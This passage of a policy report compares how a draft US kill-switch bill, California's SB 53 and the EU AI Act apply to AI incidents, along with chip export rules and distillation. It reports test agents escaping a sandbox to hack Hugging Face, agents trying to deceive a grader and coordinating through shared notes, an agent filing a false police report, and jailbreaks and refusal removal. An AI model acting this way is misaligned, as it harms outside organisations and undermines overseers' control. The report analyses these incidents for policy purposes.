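Providers can themselves do more to prevent distillation. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic limited customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that better safeguards of this kind have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The three US agencies also suggested that providers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that innocent customers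 who came under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why.

### What the US government decided

By early December 2026 the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou found in mid-October that it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and a month later NDTV reported that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. Officials were considering a weaker measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

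Diplomacy may explain some of this restraint. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne.

On August 4 the White House gave AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Testing is voluntary and covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), citing US media. American open-weight models are exempt at first but may have to be tested later if their abilities improve sharply.

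An article in Tech Policy Press argues that although banning open models would be a terrible idea, that is no reason to exempt them from the duties that apply to closed ones. The exemption may make little practical difference while the best American open models are well behind the frontier. If one caught up, testing it before release would be especially important, because the developer could not withdraw it afterwards. A threshold based on ability alone would already exempt weaker models, whether open or closed.

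The government acted most firmly on chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which let them use the hardware without importing it. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that these rentals could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

Since November 19, suppliers have needed a US licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. Some operators that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027 to get permission to continue. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the department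 had already said it would not enforce.

The new rule may face legal challenges. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it more authority over remote access. Congress had not passed the bill when the department issued the rule.

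If the rule survives, it could slow Chinese development considerably. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected Chinese models to fall further behind US models in the near term, but thought the switch to Chinese chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to US controls in the longer term.

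The rule applies whether a Chinese company plans to publish its next model or keep it closed. It therefore addresses Amodei's main worry more directly than the risks of open weights. It may delay the release of a more dangerous open model, or of one that defenders would have found useful, but people who have already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it.

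## Which cases a US bill, California law and EU law reach

One bill and two laws set out what developers must do about the dangers of their models. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Lawmakers had in mind large companies that sell access to closed models. The texts work best for that case and less well for internal tests, published weights and criminal users. The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors cite as a reason to pass it.

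### Who has to comply

All three texts use computing power to separate the most advanced models from the rest, and the two American ones also include revenue criteria. The American figures below come from the posted draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | Which models | Which companies |
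|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | Developed with computing power worth more than $100 million | Those that offer hosted access and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | All developers of such models, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in total yearly revenue |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |

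A common way to estimate the number of training operations, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Take an invented model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns from 40 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of California's. A model's total size can mislead here, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

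The bill sets its threshold in dollars, so the number of operations needed to reach it depends on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rent falls to $1, the same money buys twice as many. The draft refers to the "prevailing market price" but doesn't make clear whether that is the price when the company trained the model or the price today. If it is today's price, the law could stop covering a model as computing gets cheaper, even though the model is no less dangerous.

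The revenue test has a similar problem because the draft counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading Anthropic would have had no duties for it in its first months. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would run the scheme, could clarify this when it updates the definitions, which the draft requires within 90 days and every year after that.

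Whether a company is a large developer under SB 53 depends on its total revenue, so Meta's advertising sales count. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little does not qualify as one. It must still publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

EU law treats a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with computing power above a set threshold, but the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's law allows neither, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions.

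Here is how the texts apply to four situations, assuming that the model and the company are big enough:

| Situation | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model on sale (Fable 5) | Covered. The seller must be able to shut it down, but officials can order this only after certain incidents | Covered. The seller must publish its safety plans and risk assessments | Covered. The seller must test the model and reduce its risks |
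| A model under internal test (the Hugging Face breach) | Probably not covered, because the draft excludes incidents during structured testing | Partly covered. The law regulates internal use, but few incidents are serious enough to report | Mostly not covered, because the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market |
| Published weights (Kimi K3) | Unclear. The draft is about hosted access, and nobody can shut down downloaded copies | Covered, because publishing weights counts as deploying a model | Covered, with lighter duties for open models unless they pose systemic risk |
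| A criminal user (the Poipet scammers) | Covered only through the provider, which must be able to suspend accounts | No duties for the user | Few duties for the user, though a ban on harmful manipulation may cover some scams |

### A closed model on sale

Under the draft, a company like Anthropic would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down altogether. Anthropic could do all of this already, as it showed when it withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the June export order. The bigger change is that DHS could order a company to act. It could do so once it had determined, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

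- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

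The last of these has no minimum level of harm, so the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking might qualify. Companies would have to report each incident within 15 days of learning of it, so DHS could receive many trivial reports. But an order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the draft lists milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down or switching customers to an earlier version.

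A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. DHS would have to tell Congress what it had ordered and why. In June, by contrast, members of Congress had to write to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to find out which procedure he had used.

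In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors complain that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they present their bill as an answer. But the draft would probably not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to help them find software flaws. The model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody had died. Officials could argue that Anthropic never intended the model to write exploits, but the draft's examples of loss of control all involve a model acting on its own, not a person misusing it.

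The draft bill uses the words "credible risk" in the part about the controls a company must have ready. DHS could make Anthropic build a way to slow Fable 5 down in response to such a risk, but could not order Anthropic to use it until an incident had occurred. Some supporters describe a wider power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

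Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that companies with good controls will win more customers. If so, companies already have a reason to build the controls, which weakens the case for a legal duty. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues more convincingly that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement.

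California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it launches a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law gives nobody the power to stop a sale. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, which carry fines of up to $1 million each.

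California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic argued in June that the Amazon findings mattered little because other companies' models could produce the same results, but that would not be enough for information to qualify for this exclusion. The law therefore rules out one form of the marginal-risk argument, in which each developer points to the previous developer's release.

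Developers write their own frameworks, so enforcement can turn into an argument about what they promised. A month after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The EU AI Act requires more before a sale, although the Commission does not approve each model in advance. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. It must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the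 risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

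### A model under internal test

The draft of the Kill Switch Act excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definitions of an incident and of loss of control. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking bad behaviour, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

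The more natural reading of the draft is that DHS could not have issued an order and that OpenAI would not have had to report the breach. The exclusion covers red-teaming and "other structured testing", and the draft does not define the second term or limit it to controlled environments. A court might still decide that an attack on another company's servers takes place outside the test, wherever it began, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs.

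The posted draft of the bill is dated July 13, before the breach became public, so the sponsors could not have had the breach in mind when they wrote it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI admitted its part on July 21, and the sponsors announced the bill on July 23, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The sponsors then cited the breach in support of the bill. Their announcement attributes the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, although most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

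The draft applies to companies that make a covered technology available to others. OpenAI might have duties for that unreleased model because it sells other advanced models, but the wording leaves room to argue that the draft doesn't cover a model nobody outside the company can use.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers test models by provoking bad behaviour, and a company might look less hard if it had to report every instance it provoked. The sponsors could keep that benefit by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. On August 6, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because closed models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies, according to his office. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed hacks that began in tests, so a bill that keeps the exclusion would not cover the events he described.

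California regulates internal use directly. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and how it deals with the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. AGORA's copy of the law does not define internal use, but tests with tens of thousands of agents would very likely count.

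The incident reporting rules are much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Hugging Face breach caused far fewer than 50 casualties, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage.

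Another kind of reportable incident under SB 53 might cover the breach. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts such behaviour in testing only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and many of the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a grader. Whether that grader was a "control" and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe are both debatable. Outsiders cannot easily find out how OpenAI answered those questions, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

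The EU AI Act mostly does not cover internal tests. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes that have not reached the market. OpenAI called the main model in the attack an internal prototype. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory and does not include a model's escape from one.

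Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, however, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The Commission takes a middle position in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so a developer must manage systemic risks well before launch. This approach covers a model that eventually goes on sale, but one that its developer keeps for itself may never come under the rules, even if it is the company's most capable.

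GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, is a commercial model, so OpenAI may have had duties for it in the EU. Under the code of practice that OpenAI and other developers have signed, they should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to the Commission within days. It would be odd if the duty to report an attack depended on which of two models working together did a particular part of it.

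### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI under two general laws, both much older than SB 53, over the breach and other incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. SB 53 does not bar the suit, because its duties add to those under other laws.

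The unfair-competition claim alleges in part that OpenAI was dishonest when it assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. The state also objects to the agents' access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 has a rule against misleading statements too, but it covers only catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its framework. The older unfair-competition law does not require California to show that anyone was at risk of catastrophe.

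A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that unsafe tests put so many organisations and people at risk that their benefit to society cannot justify them. The state also argues in its complaint that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments. California counties and cities won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. But lead paint was already in people's homes, while the harm to the general public from OpenAI's tests lies mostly in possible future incidents, which is likely to be harder to prove.

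Attorney General Rob Bonta said the rule was the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Because the rule covers testing, his theory applies even to a model that no customer has used. The draft Kill Switch Act probably does not cover such a model, and the EU AI Act mostly leaves it out. Bonta also rejected talk of rogue AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given the choice to test models known to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

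OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, and California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

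The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each loss of control as a violation, 80 of them would cost each of the two OpenAI entities $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

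That order could matter more than the money, depending on its terms. The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments. If a court required OpenAI to leave its refusals and filters on, tests of dangerous abilities would be nearly useless. The court could instead require proper isolation and monitoring, which would address what went wrong in July without spoiling the results. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

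Four nonprofit groups filed a broader suit under the same Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with the Hugging Face breach and adds other incidents, such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems. One of the groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, also supports the Kill Switch Act.

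Private groups, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property through the conduct they complain about. Their complaint also treats the dangers of all frontier AI as one problem, with executives' statements about human extinction alongside breaches of particular websites. Bonta's case is easier to turn into a court order because it concerns one company's testing.

### Published weights

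The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A model that people download and run themselves does not obviously fit that description. Moonshot AI also sells access to Kimi K3 on its own servers, so the bill could cover the company if it earned enough.

The draft does not make clear whether the duty to "shut down such technology" covers copies that people have downloaded. If it does, no company within the bill's reach can lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. If it covers only the company's own servers, Moonshot can comply, but the downloaded copies keep running after an order. Companies that host someone else's model could also be covered, because the draft includes anyone who operates it for customers. Those hosts could carry out the duty, but few are likely to earn $500 million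 from such models.

The only direct guidance on open weights is in the instructions for updating the definitions. DHS must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", along with the burden on small businesses and the need to cover abilities that matter to national security. A future secretary could use this to exempt open-weight developers or to cover more of them. That is a large question to leave to a department that would have to produce its first rule within 90 days.

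California lawmakers had the same argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. It would have required AI developers to include shutoff switches and test their models for safety before release, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. Open-weight developers objected that they could not switch off copies they did not control. The legislature then limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, and the Kill Switch Act could use the same wording. SB 1047 also measured its own $100 million threshold at prices from the start of training, which avoids the uncertainty about changing prices.

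Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it focused on the largest models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He set up a working group to study the problem (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025), and SB 53 followed a year later.

SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, so it avoids the problem of shutting down downloaded copies. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing the weights. A large open-weight developer therefore has to publish the same risk assessments as a closed one. The main test is whether its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic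 risks and need further legislation.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A provider can lose this exemption if the licence limits who may use the model, or for what. The exemption also does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so the developer of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 operations normally has the same duties as Anthropic.

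Applying those duties before release makes sense for open weights, because the developer can still decide not to release the model. After release, a Commission order to withdraw Kimi K3 from the EU market would not remove the copies people already had.

Someone who alters a published model may have no duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become the model's provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule exempts small businesses that adapt a model for their own use, but it also exempts people who remove refusals, the change that most makes a published model easier to misuse.

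### A criminal user

None of the three texts creates a separate offence of using AI to commit a crime. Fraud and hacking are already illegal, whatever tools people use. The texts affect criminals mainly through the rules they set for companies that provide the models.

The draft Kill Switch Act would require a provider to be able to suspend accounts that it or DHS had identified as posing a risk of an incident, a violation of law or a breach of the provider's terms of service. This requirement would cover a scam network that uses ChatGPT, although OpenAI can already ban the network's accounts. DHS could order bans only after one of the four kinds of incident, and a romance scam in which the model writes what the scammer asks for is not one of them. After a qualifying incident, the reference to terms of service could become a concern, because DHS could ask a company to cut off people who had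 broken no law.

Whether SB 53 covers malicious use of a model depends on what the user is trying to do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so a developer has to consider people who would use its model for that. For cyberattacks and ordinary crimes, the definition covers only conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

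When the state-backed group used Claude Code in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. An attack like that would probably fall outside the law's definition even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, unless the model had also escaped someone's control. The same damage would count if an agent had caused it unsupervised. That distinction is hard to defend because the law's own findings list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

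The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating what the criminal does. Since February 2025, it has banned the use of AI systems that deliberately manipulate or deceive people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm. The ban could cover a network that uses a chatbot to trick someone into handing over their savings, but a fine is unlikely to deter a criminal in Poipet who already risks prison for fraud. The Act's effect on providers matters more, because providers of systemic-risk models must look for ways people could misuse those models and reduce the danger.

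Neither the US bill nor California or EU law reaches a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, because the gang has no provider and is not a developer with $500 million in revenue.

### A ban defined by capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, has no compute threshold in its main definition. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying two kinds of system. The first can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

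The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. However, the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

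A ban on development would apply to models that a company only tests internally as well as to those it sells. The wording about easy modification suits open weights, where a developer has to consider how other people might modify the model. But the planned department would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, which it could not do for weights that people had already downloaded. The bill would hardly affect scammers, for whom a mediocre model is good enough.

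The definition may already cover systems in use, because in December 2026 the best models match or beat experts at many kinds of intellectual work, and nobody has settled how many kinds make a "broad range". The bill also targets "precursor" traits, such as subverting shutdown commands. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, today's AI has the traits the bill would ban.

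The seriousness of this objection depends on what happens to a model with such a trait. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the ability to subvert shutdown commands as a ground for prohibition. If that is right, a company could commit a crime by owning a model it already sells. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which sounds more like an order to repair the model. Even so, the ability to hack could be difficult to remove if Anthropic is right that it comes with general skill at coding.

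A capability test covers a small model that turns out to be dangerous, which a compute test misses. Its main weakness is that a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, when the offence under this bill might already be complete, whereas the developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before starting it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to take this into account when it recommends new definitions, and to prefer ones that let developers know early whether the law applies to them. The EU's approach handles both problems reasonably well, because computing power gives developers early notice and the Commission can still designate a smaller model once its abilities become clear.

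## The cases compared, and objections to dividing the risks

A legal threshold, whether based on computing power or ability, determines which companies have duties. It does not show where the danger in a particular case came from, or what would have reduced it. Asking the same questions about very different cases helps to show both: how capable the model was, how people ran it, who held the weights and what the people involved intended.

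The comparison below includes one new case, from Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. In interviews, 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, described using major frontier systems since 2023 to improve weapons and tactics, study failed attacks and keep their operations secret.

| Case | Capability | Who ran the system | Who held the weights | Human intent | Safeguards | Who could have stopped it |
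|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Frontier | Amazon researchers, through Anthropic's service | Anthropic | Research | On, but bypassed | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face breach | Frontier | OpenAI | OpenAI | Testing | Mostly off | OpenAI |
| MJ Rathbun | Unknown | An anonymous hobbyist | Unknown | Probably careless | No approval step before posting | The operator |
| Kimi K3 release | Some months behind the frontier | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with a copy | Varies | Refusals that users can remove | Moonshot, until it published |
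| Espionage through Claude Code | Frontier | A state-backed group | Anthropic | Hostile | On, but deceived | Anthropic, by closing accounts |
| Poipet scams | Ordinary chatbot skills were enough | The scam network | OpenAI | Hostile, though some workers may have been coerced | On, but insufficient | OpenAI, messaging services or police |
| Boko Haram | Frontier at the time | Members of the group | Probably the developers | Hostile | Insufficient | No single provider |

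The Fable 5, Hugging Face and espionage cases all involved a frontier model whose weights stayed with the developer, but they needed different remedies: a better classifier, a better-isolated test and account bans.

The people running a system often don't hold its weights, and this can divide responsibility even when nobody means harm. When OpenAI's models overstepped in tests run by AISI and other outside evaluators, the evaluators controlled the internet connection and OpenAI controlled the models' training.

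*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) compares possible crises in a similar way. It uses six axes in total and three for each kind of crisis, which gives eight versions of each if every axis has two values. For cyberattacks, the axes are intent, how concentrated access to the capability is, and whether a person has to approve the important actions. These are close to three of the four questions used here. For loss of control, the paper replaces intent and approval with whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has begun improving itself.

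The four questions leave out legitimacy, another of the paper's axes, which is whether someone is authorised to use a capability for a particular purpose. OpenAI was entitled to test its agents' hacking skills, but not to test them on Hugging Face.

### Which single change would have prevented the harm?

An article in Breakthrough Journal urges people who argue about AI to examine "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes". Its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI and draw on their experience of debates about environmental risks. They criticise a 2025 RAND study for ruling out human extinction by nuclear war, because there are too few warheads, while finding it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to wipe people out. An AI able to take over factories to make the gas could presumably use them to make warheads too, an inconsistency that is easy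 to miss until someone writes out the steps.

The same habit helps with real cases. List the steps that led to the harm, change one, leave the others alone, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If p is the chance of the harm as things stood and q is the chance after the change, the change removes this share of the risk:

(p − q) / p

A change that cuts the chance of harm from 50% to 5% removes 90% of it. Real cases rarely allow such precise figures, but a rough estimate is often enough to tell a useful remedy from an irrelevant one.

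In the MJ Rathbun case, the most promising change would have been to how the agent was run. Its operator could have required it to ask for approval before posting anything. If Scott Shambaugh, the agent's target, was right that there was a 75% chance it acted alone, an approval step had at most a 75% chance of preventing the post, and less if the operator would have approved it without reading it. Using a different model would have been less certain to help, because the operator was already switching between several.

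No single change would clearly have stopped Boko Haram from using AI. If one company's model had refused to help, members could have tried another. On November 18, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Withholding the newest models would not have stopped the group either, because it started using AI in 2023 with much weaker ones. Some of what members wanted to learn, such as how to jump a motorcycle, looked harmless in isolation.

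The remedy would therefore have had to be either a safeguard that worked across all the major providers or ordinary counter-terrorism outside AI. The interviews are good evidence of how the group used AI, but they cannot show how many attacks would have failed without it.

In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI could have made any of several changes that would probably have been enough:

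- It could have run the test on machines with no route to the internet. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos recommended this in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. OpenAI would have had to install any software the agents needed in advance.
- It could have used the harness and instructions from its commercial products, which greatly reduced attacks on outside systems in its later experiments.
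- It could have turned on auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, this would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked.
- It could have stopped the test after the alert of June 27.

Removing the apparently impossible tasks would also have helped. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board, and the other 700 made up 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But agents had started leaving each other notes during training in May, so removing the unsolved tasks might not have prevented the trouble entirely.

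Monitoring is a less certain remedy than OpenAI suggests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings it received. Another alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had then stopped the test.

Better security at Hugging Face would have protected that company, but perhaps not others. The agents had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

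The drawbacks of a change also matter. Leaving OpenAI's commercial filters on would have prevented the breach but made the test useless, whereas isolating the machines would have let the test serve most of its purpose.

When any one of several changes would have been enough to prevent a harm, the percentages of risk they remove cannot be read as shares of the blame. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed with three safeguards switched off, but any one of them would have stopped it 90% of the time. Switching on any one of them then removes 90% of the risk, and the three figures add up to 270%.

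With all three safeguards switched on, the attack would succeed once in 1,000 attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if the safeguards fail independently. If they share a flaw that defeats all three 5% of the time, the attack would succeed about 50 times in 1,000. In July, the agents used one shared package service both to communicate with each other and to reach the internet, so one weak point undermined two barriers. OpenAI now recommends controls that overlap but do not depend on one another.

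These judgements also need testing, because a fix that looks convincing on paper can fail when someone runs the model again. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes.

### How developers, distributors and governments contribute

Different organisations may control the steps that lead to an attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack using AI. It defines "major" using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

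Stephen Casper described a risk from open weights in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A developer publishes a model, then someone trains away its refusals and uploads the altered copy for others to use. He said the right search terms turn up 15,000 such models on Hugging Face.

Each party could interrupt this sequence. The developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, the platform could refuse to host the altered copy, and a government could require tests before publication. Each could also blame the other two for not acting. The platform's refusal is probably the weakest measure, because people can share the copy elsewhere, but it would still make the copy harder for a novice to find.

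Removing safeguards from an open model costs much less than adding them. Casper said the best training against jailbreaks usually takes more than a million hours of chip time, which would cost over $2 million at $2 an hour. He estimated that altering an open model costs a few thousand dollars at most. He considers the full set of safeguards available for a closed model quite strong.

He expects a major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Since every model is open or closed, this prediction excludes only well-safeguarded closed models. The Government Accountability Office's results suggest that few models are well safeguarded against every kind of attack. Its investigators obtained plans for bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, whereas Casper said developers worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risks.

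The Belfer Center's scenarios all begin with someone who wants to commit terrorism. They do not cover an accident like the Hugging Face breach, although some of the same decisions about safeguards would affect both.

### Mistakes about intent, openness and capability

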